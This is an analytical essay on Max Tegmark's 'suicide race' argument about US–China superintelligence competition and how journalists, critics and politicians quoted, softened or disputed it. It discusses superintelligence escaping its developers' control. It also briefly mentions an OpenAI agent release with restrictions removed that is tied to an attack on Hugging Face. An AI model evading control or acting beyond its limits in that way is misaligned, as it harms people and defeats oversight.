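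Xue said it was inaccurate to describe an AI race between the United States and China, and instead described a global contest to make the best safe and reliable model. He also said that China's rules had supported its progress in AI "in a balanced way", and that regulators tried to avoid heavy punishment unless there was a clear danger to the public. His account makes the Chinese government sound less like it is preparing to forbid AGI than Tegmark's does, although Zeng said that he and Xue had both joined the statement against superintelligence.

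The hostile reactions that Pekingnology quotes do not address Tegmark's claim. Fox News reported criticism of Sanders for "cozying up" to Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

On July 30, 2026, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* opened with a clip of Trump saying that China had "virtually no controls" and that whoever wins with AI is going to win. Tegmark responded to the clip unprompted, saying that whoever builds superintelligence first "will lose and take the rest of the world with them". When co-host Amy Goodman returned to the clip and asked what the government should regulate, he called China a red herring that lobbyists use. He said China had cracked down on AI companies only weeks earlier and required labels on AI-generated content.

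Those examples contradict Trump, but they are rules about products and would not keep a state laboratory from building AGI. Tegmark also said that agreements with China would be "quite easy" once there was political will. The hosts did not ask how anyone would check that China was keeping such agreements, and moved on to a clip of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

| Date | Appearance | Who brought up China or the race with it | Did Tegmark say "suicide race"? |
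|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | The Lever, free episode | Tegmark | No |
| November 2024 | Web Summit, panel | The moderator | Yes |
| November 2024 | Talk reported by Nextgov | Tegmark | Yes |
| October 2025 | Glenn Beck | The host | Yes |
| October 2025 | The World, as published | Nobody | No |
| April 2026 | Sanders's panel, in Pekingnology | Sanders | No |
| July 2026 | Democracy Now! | The hosts, with the clip of Trump | No |

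Tegmark used the phrase only when China was part of the conversation, though not every time China came up. Seven appearances are too few to establish a rule, but there is reason to expect the connection. Tegmark usually denies that the contest is an arms race before calling it a suicide race, which makes sense only if somebody has just assumed that it is an arms race.

It is less clear why he did not use the phrase in 2026. He may have had a better slogan for those audiences, since he told both Sanders and Democracy Now! about a race to "replace" people, first as companions and workers and eventually as decision-makers. He was also talking about children who had killed themselves, so "suicide race" would have been an awkward metaphor.

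### The left, the right and business

Tegmark repeats much of his material to different audiences. He told both Beck's audience and The World's that a few men in San Francisco who drink too much Red Bull should not decide the future of humanity. He used the example of a zoo, where the smarter species is never the one in the cages, on The World, at Sanders's panel and on Democracy Now!. He also mentioned his young son on The World and at Sanders's panel. The main differences are in whom he blames and what he offers his listeners.

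With left-wing hosts he talks more about corporate power. He told Sirota that companies under commercial pressure were merging with powerful AI into a "human machine hybrid" monster that would need fewer and fewer people, and that a technology company with billions of digital employees might effectively become the government. On Democracy Now! he said that companies want robots with two arms and two legs because these can replace every worker, so that the money now paid in wages would go to the machines' owners. He told both Sanders and Democracy Now! that AI is less regulated than sandwiches, because a health inspector can close a sandwich shop with rats in the kitchen but cannot stop the owner from releasing a superintelligence instead of selling sandwiches.

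With Beck's listeners, Tegmark spoke more about national strength and family. He talked about an American victory in the Cold War and about technology executives who might make his son merge with a machine without asking the parents. He defended regulation by calling the lack of safety standards "corporate welfare for AI companies". He also used the patriotic argument beyond conservative audiences, telling Sanders that countries could work on becoming economically and militarily strong once they gave up on superintelligence.

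Tegmark's use of the Cold War differs more between the programs. He told Beck that the superpowers avoided nuclear war without needing to promise each other anything. On Democracy Now!, he said that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter distrusted each other and still made "a lot of deals". Both points fit his plan, because he expects each country to restrain its own companies before the two countries negotiate. But someone who heard only one of the programs could reasonably conclude that he wanted a treaty or that he thought one unnecessary, depending on which program it was.

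Tegmark talks to business audiences mostly about products. In Lisbon, he asked who wanted AI that cures diseases, and many hands went up. When he asked who wanted AI that would make humanity economically obsolete and replace it, none did. The vote was lopsided partly because of the wording, since someone who wants AGI may not expect or want it to replace people. He also described a kind of tool the audience could build. People would specify what it should do, and a powerful AI that nobody trusts would write it, along with a proof that it meets the specification. People would not have to understand the tool, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

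Unleash's *Tool AI* (2025), the abstract for his May 2025 keynote, promises a golden age without AGI and does not mention a race. Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, an AI-generated account of his return to Lisbon in 2025, also describes his talk there as an optimistic one about useful tools.

### What the write-ups changed

Organizers and broadcasters often gave more prominence to Tegmark's hopes than to his warning. His prediction that the United States and China "will intervene" is in the headline of the Web Summit account, ahead of the danger that would make them act. The writer also says that Tegmark "conceded" that China would not rush into AGI, but this was not a concession, because China's self-interest is half of his answer to the objection. MIT News picked out a remark about safety standards from *Beyond the Valley*, which he had introduced as "an optimistic note".

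Tegmark's own organization, the Future of Life Institute, made a similar choice when it published the Lisbon talk that December as *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (2024). In its newsletter, the institute reproduced a post in which he called AGI "so uncontrollable that China won't want it either". The post makes the "suicide race" argument without using that phrase.

Blaze Media (2025), the conservative company that Beck founded, changed more of what Tegmark said. Its article presents the radio interview as a list of four ways to resist an "AI revolution". The writer credits President Trump with putting the United States "back on top", although Tegmark had not mentioned him. Tegmark had also told Beck that thalidomide harmed over 100,000 American babies, the same false figure he used against Ball. The article omits the word "American", but the number is about ten times too high even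 for the whole world.

The article then says that superintelligence is a "suicide race" because people "will become slaves to a digital master". Those words come from Beck. He had warned that AI could become "a master and not a tool", and after thanking Tegmark at the end of the interview he told his listeners that they could become slaves to a superintelligence. Tegmark fears instead that people would be replaced, as other species have been. He told Sanders that superintelligent machines would build their own robot factories and would not "need us for anything".

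## How journalists quoted, softened, reversed or dismissed it

"Suicide race" is easier to quote than to paraphrase, because Tegmark first denies that there is an arms race and then gives the same contest another name. A reporter who leaves out the denial can end up describing an arms race that turns out badly. The reports from Lisbon are useful for checking whether this happened, because he said nearly the same thing to several audiences in one week of November 2024. Web Summit quoted him as saying on stage, "It's not an arms race between the US and China."

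The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports a 2023 interview in which Tegmark used a milder phrase than "suicide race". In October 2025 RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, covered the institute's call for a prohibition under a gentle headline, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race*. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* rejects the prohibition outright.

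| Report | What Tegmark or the institute said | What the report made of it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | The AGI race is a suicide race, not an arms race | The same sentence, with his reasons | Quoted in full |
| Newsio, reposting CNBC | The same, because AGI is closer than control of it | The full quotation, after an opening in which China may get ahead | Loosely paraphrased, then quoted in full |
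| Davies | The race between countries is not an arms race | An arms race that Elon Musk could calm | Turned back into an arms race, then quoted |
| Dupré | The race to superintelligence is "probably a suicide race" | The cliff, but no race between countries | Left out |
| The Decoder | Companies are in a "race to the bottom" | The same phrase | Quoted, but the phrase was milder |
| RTHK | Superintelligence should be prohibited for now | Leaders "urge caution" | Softened |
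| Mindplex | The same | A halt would "cede ground in a new arms race" | Dismissed |

Articles chosen because they are about Tegmark can illustrate these treatments but cannot show how common each one is. A search for "suicide race" finds the reports that kept the phrase and misses most of those that dropped it, so it may overstate how faithful journalists were. To measure the proportions, researchers would have to collect every article from a fixed list of outlets over a fixed period and have at least two people sort each one independently, though this still would not show what readers remembered.

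### Euronews and the "arms race"

Pascale Davies interviewed Tegmark at Web Summit, and Euronews published her report on November 16, 2024, under the headline "Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race between the US and China". Davies begins with Musk's influence on Trump and then reports Tegmark's warning that "any geopolitical AI arms race would result in humanity's 'suicide race'". Tegmark told her that in the geopolitical race "the whole framing is wrong", because it is not an arms race to build AGI first but "just a suicide race". The headline and opening still present it as an arms race.

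Saying that an arms race *results in* a suicide race implies an earlier stage when the ordinary rules apply and a country might still win, or at least get out in time. Tegmark does not think a race to AGI has such a stage. The word "would" also makes the race sound hypothetical, but he thought it had already begun.

The headline also changes Tegmark's remedy. He wanted the United States to adopt AI safety standards "not to appease China" but for its own purposes. He said it would make a big difference whether Trump listened to Musk or to opponents of regulation, and he praised Musk for supporting a California AI bill. In his account, China adopts its own standards for its own purposes too, and Musk has no part in that. Because people usually calm an arms race by getting the rivals to negotiate or trust each other, the headline makes Musk sound like a mediator between Washington and Beijing,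 a role that nothing Davies quotes supports.

Davies had some excuse. An editor may have written the headline, and Tegmark did say "arms race" in the interview, about the contest "within the United States between different companies". But she introduces this remark by writing that "as well as a corporate AI race there is also an AI arms race", as though the arms race were separate from the corporate one. This seems to swap his labels, since he had called the contest between companies an arms race and the contest between countries a suicide race.

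Tegmark's own usage was also inconsistent. The companies don't fit his definition of an arms race, because he had told Fridman that whichever of them built AGI soon would lose control of it. He may have meant only that they were competing hard. Four days after the Euronews report, the institute used the term loosely again. The summary above Tegmark's statement on the "Manhattan Project" for AGI reads, "To do so would be a suicide race", which describes a single country's program as a race.

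The Euronews report presents the claim accurately after its first paragraph. Davies quotes Tegmark's denial twice, once as a displayed quotation and once in the text, right after Trump's podcast remark that "we have to take the lead over China", so readers can see what Tegmark is disagreeing with. She also includes his plainest explanation of why the winner's nationality doesn't matter: "If you manage to go extinct who cares if you're Chinese, French, or American." But people who saw only the headline, in search results or on social media, could have thought that an AI expert believes in the arms race.

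### CNBC and Nextgov

CNBC's December 2024 article, as Newsio reposted it, also starts inaccurately and improves. The reporter opens by writing that China's race to build smarter-than-human AI "may put it ahead of the U.S." but could also weaken the Communist Party's hold on the country, and then attributes this view to Tegmark. Tegmark does think the technology could weaken the Party's hold, but the claim about getting ahead nearly reverses his view, since he denies that building AGI would put anybody ahead. The headline also describes China "beating the U.S." while keeping the technology from threatening Beijing's rule.

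The reporter makes a smaller mistake in the next sentence, writing that Tegmark called "the narrative of a geopolitical battle" a suicide race. Tegmark thinks the race itself would be fatal.

CNBC later gave more of his argument than Euronews had. It quoted him as saying that people are much closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it, "and that means" the race is a suicide race. Because CNBC included this premise, readers can see that finding a way to control AGI in time would refute the claim. CNBC also reported an unusually strong form of his prediction about Beijing, that China would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

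CNBC sought comment on Tegmark's story about Musk's meeting with Chinese officials from China's foreign ministry, which was not immediately available, and from Musk through Tesla. It also interviewed two analysts, Abishur Prakash and Kendra Schaefer. Prakash, a geopolitical strategist in Toronto, said that China sees AI as a means to both "geopolitical power and domestic growth", and hopes to use it to shift the global balance of power. Schaefer would not count on China to limit itself out of fear for Party rule, but her disagreement with Tegmark was limited. She thought that countries would ideally regulate themselves together once the dangers of competition exceeded the rewards, and said that some Chinese policymakers wanted an international body under the United Nations, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

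The reporter introduces Prakash by commenting that geopolitics "remains front and center" despite Tegmark's view. But Tegmark does not deny that the two governments are competing. He says they are making a mistake by competing, so evidence of competition does not count against his view.

Nextgov reported the claim most accurately. Its article on Tegmark's talk includes the sentence about the suicide race, the line from *WarGames* and his reason for thinking that no government has an incentive to play. But it quotes nobody who disagrees. It mentions what unnamed "critics may argue" and "optimists may claim", and follows each with Tegmark's reply. Tegmark also criticizes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who he says sees AGI as the next step in evolution, and Andreessen, who he says tweeted that AGI is "gloriously inherently uncontrollable". The article includes no response from either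 man. CNBC's version is muddled, but it leaves readers better able to judge whether the claim is true.

### What Futurism left out

Dupré covered the *TIME* essay for Futurism in the spring of 2023. She kept its comparison with *Don't Look Up* and its closing image of a cliff, but left out the suicide race and the objection about China.

The omission was reasonable for a short article, since the phrase takes up so little of the essay, but it changes the argument. In Futurism's version, "humanity" is racing toward the cliff as a single body, and people are failing to stop because they have not noticed the edge. The missing half-sentence is about the problem that two countries might both notice the edge and carry on anyway, each for fear of the other. The AI-generated abstract with one online listing of Tegmark's (2023) essay kept the claim, describing a race between nations as "ultimately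 a suicide race benefiting only the resulting superintelligence", but left out his "probably".

Dupré doubted whether AGI is coming, writing that many experts either do not expect it at all or think it is a very long way off. She found Tegmark's answer to them "arguably" not very convincing. He had cited a Microsoft study that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which she thought read more like marketing material. A warning from Bengio impressed her more, because it was about how little people understand the models that already exist. She still agreed with part of the institute's program, seemingly without relying on the suicide race claim, and wrote that many experts wanted to slow down the most advanced AI however far off AGI might be.

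### "Race to the bottom" in *The Guardian*

Tegmark himself used the milder phrase "race to the bottom" in a September 2023 interview with *The Guardian*, when discussing why companies had ignored the pause letter. The Decoder, a news site about AI, put the phrase in the first sentence of its report.

The milder phrase came with a different argument. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that nobody should build more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards, and that "agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause." He also wanted strict control of open-source models and compared sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons. The Decoder mentions neither China nor a finish line. Someone who knew Tegmark only from this report would correctly think he was worried about corporate haste, but would not know that he had an answer for people who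 worry about China.

### The October 2025 statement

Journalists had an obvious opportunity to ask about China when the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Eight written reports on the statement do not mention China, and where they describe a race, it is between companies.

In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) wrote for the Associated Press that the statement was aimed at technology giants like Google, OpenAI and Meta "that are racing each other". Asked whether he had approached Musk again, Tegmark said he had written to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. He said he felt for them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they could not resist the pressure to keep going. He added that this was why it was so important "to stigmatize the race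 to superintelligence", to the point where the American government steps in.

That remark helps explain the phrase "suicide race". Tegmark believes the claim, but he also wants the race to become disreputable, and a frightening name helps. Reporters who use the name without attributing it to him also help, perhaps unintentionally.

O'Brien also asked whether warnings about superintelligence feed the hype that companies use to sell their products. Tegmark agreed that many things were overhyped and that investors should be careful. But he said AI had moved much faster over the previous four years than most people had predicted.

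Several reporters supplied the word "race" themselves. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* says companies are racing "according to the statement", but the institute had written only that many leading companies have "the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade". Companies can share a goal without racing each other, so the competition was the reporter's inference, though a fair one. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* says the companies are continuing "a race to create superintelligence" after warning of the risks themselves. It also discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* uses "rush" instead, and treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing,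 so readers can't tell which achievement would end the race.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed a story that appeared under very different headlines. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) is close to the text, in which more than 700 people call for "an end to the development" of AI that can outsmart humans, though "AI giants" refers to the scientists and could be misread as the companies. RTHK printed the same opening, but its headline has the leaders urging "caution" in a "super AI race". That is a weaker demand, because urging caution implies that development will continue. The only mention of a race in AFP's text is in a quotation from Aguirre, who said that AI corporations were "racing toward smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people".

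Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but does not say who is racing. Just before the quotation, she reports that 5% support unregulated development, so a reader could infer that the 95% came from that figure. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) is a few sentences long and does not mention a race.

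Bloomberg's story, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for Ban on AI Superintelligence*, also doesn't mention a race, but it comes closest to the dispute over competitiveness. It reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had pushed back against regulation that might slow a promising sector. Tegmark replied that he was in touch with Sacks, who wanted big data centers for research but had never seemed to be "salivating about building a digital overlord". Tegmark was applying his usual distinction between useful AI and superintelligence to Sacks. Sacks had not signed the statement, and Bloomberg does not quote him on whether he accepts the distinction.

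China appeared in The World's coverage of the statement only in the picture above the interview, which shows the DeepSeek and ChatGPT icons on a phone in Beijing.

The reports probably left China out because the statement doesn't mention it, and because the Duchess of Sussex signing alongside Steve Bannon makes a better news story than a disagreement about what Beijing would do. But the omission made the proposal look easier than it is, since Congress could by itself stop a race among American companies, but not one that includes China. The reports also gave readers who already thought a ban would help China no reason to change their minds, although Tegmark had been answering that objection for two and a half years.

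### Critics in the news reports

Reporters who wanted an opposing view usually quoted someone who had been arguing about something else. The Decoder's report on the statement cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it. LeCun also thought that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were overrated and heading for a dead end. If so, a race to build superintelligence with them would be harmless in Tegmark's sense, because nobody would succeed, but LeCun was not talking about the statement. Transformer reports that Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI.

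In July 2023 the British computing institute BCS circulated a letter from technologists who rejected talk of AI as a doomsday threat. Fortune (2023) quoted BCS's accompanying statement that the pause letter from Tegmark's organization had been "unrealistic and played into the hands of bad actors". Schmidt made the same objection but named a specific country.

The suicide race argument answers BCS better for some bad actors than for others. If Tegmark is right, a hostile government that builds superintelligence and loses control of it gains nothing. But a criminal who wants a somewhat better model for fraud does not need superintelligence, and could benefit from a pause that only honest companies observe. The pause letter covered every system more powerful than GPT-4, so BCS had a point about the letter, but that point does not apply to a ban on superintelligence alone.

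A critic in a news report rarely gets more than a sentence or two, and Tegmark rarely gets to reply. But in the debate Shapira hosted, the part on national security, China and the AI race lasted almost nineteen minutes.

### Commentators who dismissed the danger

Opinion writers themselves rejected the claim, but most were criticizing the pause letter, the 2025 statement or the AI companies and did not discuss the phrase "suicide race".

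Some called the whole fear speculative. In September 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that belief in a "sci-fi-esque" superintelligence had long existed in corners of Silicon Valley and was now gaining prominence among policymakers. The adjective conveys doubt but gives no reason for it. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) argues in its subheading that being able to imagine something terrible does not mean it will happen. That is true, but it also applies to the fear of a permanent Chinese dictatorship, so the principle does not favor racing over stopping.

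The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, repeated the charge at the end of 2025. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarizes an op-ed by Daniel Castro, who argued that calls for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence". He wanted the government to monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems instead. According to the summary, a ban would weaken national security, and nations that restrict inquiry have historically fallen behind.

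ITIF's claim that today's AI systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" became much harder to defend seven months later, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The historical precedents are also of limited use here, because none of the research that nations regretted restricting could have escaped from the laboratory and taken charge. But when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, Castro again called a ban "a profound mistake" in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026).

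A second group of writers looked at what would be lost under a ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* proposes listing the real threats to human existence and asking whether advanced AI would make each one better or worse. Its main example is disease. Somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but AI could also help develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one, so a ban would remove that benefit along with the risk.

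The exercise works for misuse, where people on both sides control their AI, but less well for the loss of control Tegmark fears, because a system that has escaped its developers might not make the vaccine. He would also say that a vaccine needs only tool AI. Persuasion's argument is strongest if he is wrong and the best medical research needs the kind of general system he wants to prohibit.

Of these articles, only Mindplex's revives the arms race argument. Its author finds the proposed ban "laughable", because investors want returns, the Pentagon wants superiority over its adversaries and no Western leader "will risk falling behind". This is mostly a prediction about how leaders will behave, and it could be correct even if the race ends as Tegmark says, a case the Lowy Institute's "suicide region" describes. The author goes further by writing that a halt would "cede ground", which assumes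 the ground is worth having. Tegmark's claim is that it isn't, and the article's only answer is to restate the assumption.

### Cal Newport

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, attacks the premise that anybody is close to building superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complains that its believers, when pushed, all fall back on the same story, in which an AI slightly smarter than people builds a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" that excuses them from explaining how to develop such a machine. He adds that nobody has any idea how to make current systems powerful enough to build cutting-edge computer systems on their own.

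Newport made the case again on September 10, 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that superintelligence may not be possible, and that if it is, it remains "many, many key technical innovations away". He traces the idea of self-improving AI to the 1960s and links to the paper by I. J. Good that Tegmark cites in *TIME*. Tegmark treats Good as having foreseen the technology, while Newport uses the paper's age to show how long futurists have been telling this story.

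The argument is weaker now that AI helps the leading companies build its successors, as Amodei wrote that same month. People still supervise that work, and it may not lead to superintelligence, but it is no longer fair to say that believers have a story but no evidence.

If Newport is right after all, nobody will build superintelligence, so the race to it cannot be a suicide race. But China cannot win it either. Aschenbrenner's case for hurrying depends on a machine that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. A skeptic who doesn't believe such a machine will be built has no reason to fear that China will get it first, and so lacks the strongest reason to race as well as the strongest reason to stop.

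Newport does not want the companies to carry on as they are. He thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he offers the attack on Hugging Face as his example. He says OpenAI wanted so badly to do well on a hacking test that it took a fairly common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of them. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one of them avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He accepts that OpenAI's interest in selling shares may have contributed, but he mostly blames its beliefs.

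Newport calls for outside intervention against the companies because he thinks they are "far too weird" to reform themselves. He says he is not calling for "ceding AI supremacy to China". He points out that many of the best AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models and could keep improving. Tegmark would call most of these tool AI. He and Newport agree on much of what to do about the race, even though they disagree about whether it could kill everyone.

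Newport also tries to explain why AI companies talk of catastrophe, which he calls "doom trolling". In PBS's June 2026 interview *Doom Trolling*, he suggests that frightening talk makes a product seem important, helps to recruit engineers and may bring regulations that hold back smaller competitors. He thinks the main reason, though, is that people in Silicon Valley simply talk this way. The commercial motives could apply to Amodei or Altman, but they don't explain why Tegmark, who runs a nonprofit that wants the product banned, gives similar warnings.

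The interviewer, Hari Sreenivasan, brought up China. Newport replied that no principle of product safety allows a company to release something harmful because another country is releasing it too, and that individual companies are not responsible for solving geopolitical problems. Tegmark had made nearly the same argument to Sanders that April about chatbots and children. This argument is easier to accept than the suicide race claim because it requires no prediction about superintelligence, but it is about consumer products. Governments do not apply consumer safety rules to their weapons, and an official who thinks of superintelligence as a weapon will want to know what happens to the country that builds it.

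## Similar claims by other writers and by politicians

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to calling AI an arms race before Tegmark did. On March 29, 2023, two weeks before the Fridman podcast came out, he wrote in *TIME* that if somebody built a powerful enough AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted governments to make clear "that anyone talking of arms races is a fool". *TIME* published Tegmark's essay four weeks later and, at the end of May, "AI Is Not an Arms Race" by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group known for surveying AI researchers.

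Grace wrote that one side in a classic arms race can always, in theory, get ahead and win, but that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Tegmark had used nearly the same line five weeks earlier, so she may have picked up the wording from him, but the argument was her own. In a long December 2022 essay about slowing AI down, she had explained why the arms race is a poor model for AI. Her *TIME* essay does not use the phrase "suicide race" or credit Tegmark.

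Grace compares the competitors to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. But one of them may decide to sprint, even though it could break the ice, because he thinks Bob might be about to sprint and would be less careful. Each extra runner makes a collapse more likely. In Tegmark's image of the cliff, by contrast, all the drivers go over the edge if they keep driving.

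She writes that the best choice depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much danger others add by speeding up. These are roughly the quantities that distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. She therefore does not claim that everybody must lose. Her answer is less definite than Tegmark's but easier to defend, because she does not have to show that the winner would lose control.

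Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, also from 2023, argues that fear of losing pushes companies and governments to cut safety research, so that they build superhuman AI before anyone knows how to align it. It cites as a precedent the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles and built more of their own to catch up. By the early 1960s they had learned that the United States was in the lead, which shows that a race can be dangerous even if one side has only imagined it.

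When the article appeared, Chinese chatbots were one to three years behind American ones, so it was reasonable to suspect another imaginary gap. The two countries are now nearly level, which weakens the comparison but strengthens the argument about haste.

The article quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that AI poses risks not only to the losers of the race "but also to those who win it". This is the closest it comes to calling the race suicidal, and it doesn't mention Tegmark. A government could agree with Scharre and still race, since winners of ordinary arms races take risks too.

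### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the claim in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, humans will go extinct, whichever country wins the race.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Tegmark, because their claim also covers a careful builder with no rivals. In his 2024 statement on the "Manhattan Project", Tegmark wrote that a competitive race would leave "no opportunity to solve" the problems of control, which makes the race part of the cause of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problems are so far from a solution that somebody working alone at a moderate pace would fail as well. In their view, competition mainly explains why nobody stops. They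 describe companies climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung pays more than the last but the top one kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Tegmark's image of a cliff in the fog is similar.

In his endorsement of the book, Tegmark wrote that it reveals that the competition "isn't an arms race but a suicide race". Somebody who first saw the phrase there could easily attribute it to Yudkowsky and Soares. Yudkowsky had published the essential argument for their view before Tegmark coined or adopted the phrase.

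They also disagree with Tegmark about what governments would do. They want an international treaty under which countries monitor large collections of AI chips and are willing to destroy an illegal data center by force. Tegmark predicts that every government would hold back in its own interest once it understood the danger, in which case the threat of force would hardly be necessary.

TIME's *The AI Ban We Need* (November 2025) opens with a similar argument, that no country, company or person knows how to control machines far more competent than people, so whoever develops them will probably end up at their mercy. The opening lists DeepSeek with five American developers and treats them all as having the same goal. It mentions neither Tegmark nor a suicide race.

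The essay's example is the hole in the ozone layer, which stopped growing after countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it. This example suits a ban better than nuclear arms control does, because countries gave up a whole class of products. But they had substitutes for most of those products, and nobody thought that the only country still making them would dominate the world. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence need the suicide claim, or something like it, to argue that the last country developing superintelligence wouldn't dominate the world either.

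### When the harm is war or waste

Other writers also say that nobody can win the race, but their reasons have little to do with AI escaping human control. One forum post, written days after the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, assumes for the sake of argument that an American superintelligence would be obedient and in good hands. Its author still expects China to attack before the system is finished, with catastrophic results.

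The author asks Americans to imagine that China is perhaps six months ahead in the race, that rumors suggest its secret models are much better, and that it refuses to negotiate. In this scenario, Congress concludes that the United States could not catch up and that a Chinese superintelligence would put the country at Beijing's mercy, so it issues an ultimatum and prepares a nuclear strike. The author thinks Beijing would reason the same way about an American lead. Nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War because even the weaker side could always retaliate. A superintelligence that could shoot down or disable missiles would remove that ability, so the side about to lose its deterrent would have to act while it still worked.

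This argument may persuade people who trust American engineers, which Tegmark's cannot do. Its weak step is the claim that China would strike. Until the superintelligence is finished, the United States can still retaliate, so China would be choosing certain destruction over probable subjection. Sabotage or an attack on data centers seems more likely, and neither would destroy the United States. Katzke and Futerman include a preemptive attack among the dangers, but their argument does not depend entirely on it.

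*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review subtitled "No Winners, Many Losers in U.S.-China AI Race", also warns of war. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. But much of the essay is about losses that have already happened. It estimates that American controls on chip exports have cost semiconductor companies hundreds of billions of dollars. China responded with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths. The two governments have also lost a chance to agree on safety rules, which cannot work globally without China.

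The Cairo Review essay uses "no winners" to mean nearly the opposite of what Tegmark means by it. Tegmark wants officials to take superintelligence more seriously. The essay argues that they already take it too seriously as a weapon, that they have built a policy on a decisive advantage that is still hypothetical, and that belief in that advantage could itself start a war. It mentions Tegmark only as the organizer of a safety meeting in Singapore, where he supported including Chinese organizations.

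The essay and Tegmark also propose conflicting remedies. The essay recommends that the whole industry eventually publish its model weights, because secrecy makes each side suspect that the other is ahead. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that he wanted strict control of open-source models. Publishing the weights would calm a rivalry based on suspicion, but it would also give everyone the means to build superintelligence, which is dangerous if superintelligence is uncontrollable.

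| Work | What makes the race harmful | Uses "suicide race"? | Credits Tegmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2023 | Haste may let AI win | No | No |
| Harvard International Review | Competitors neglect safety | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any superintelligence built soon kills everyone | Only in Tegmark's endorsement | No, as the source of the claim |
| Forum post, 2025 | The side that is behind attacks first | No | No |
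| The Cairo Review | War, economic losses and lost cooperation | No | Only as an organizer |
| TIME, opening | Nobody can control the result | No | No |

The shared conclusion is poor evidence that these writers borrowed from Tegmark, because anyone who believes that superintelligence would escape its makers' control can easily work out without him that there is no benefit in building it first. Use of the phrase "suicide race" would be better evidence, but apart from Tegmark's endorsement, none of these works uses it. The Lowy Institute's "suicide region" shares a word with Tegmark's phrase but comes from a different argument. Tegmark gave the idea a memorable name and repeated it more than anyone else, but he did not originate it.

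### Sanders and the bill

It matters to Tegmark's plan whether politicians believe that even the winner of the race would lose. At Bernie Sanders's event in April 2026, Tegmark said that the United States and China would have a shared incentive to stop once their "national security circles" understood what would happen to whoever finished first. An official who thinks only that AI is moving too fast does not have that incentive, and may want everybody to slow down but refuse to be the first to do so.

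According to Pekingnology's transcript, Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes." He said that Reagan and Gorbachev had both understood that nuclear war would be bad for their countries. Likewise, he said, "Losing control of this technology is not a good thing for China," or for the United States or anyone else.

Sanders shares Tegmark's view that losing control of superintelligence would be bad for both countries. Almost everyone agrees with that, including Aschenbrenner, who wants to race. Tegmark's distinctive claim is that whoever finishes first will lose control, whereas Sanders said only that people "could" lose it.

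Not all of the other panelists held the strong view either. David Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acts, but said that even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be reason enough to stop. He said the two most common replies he hears are "what about China?" and that AI is inevitable. To the first, he answered that the American government had never gone to China and asked.

Zeng Yi had signed the institute's statement against superintelligence, yet he thought a redesigned superintelligence could be "super altruistic" and live alongside people and other animals. He also doubted that anybody could prove an AI completely safe. So the panel agreed on stopping for now but disagreed about whether superintelligence must be fatal and whether the proofs Tegmark asks for can exist.

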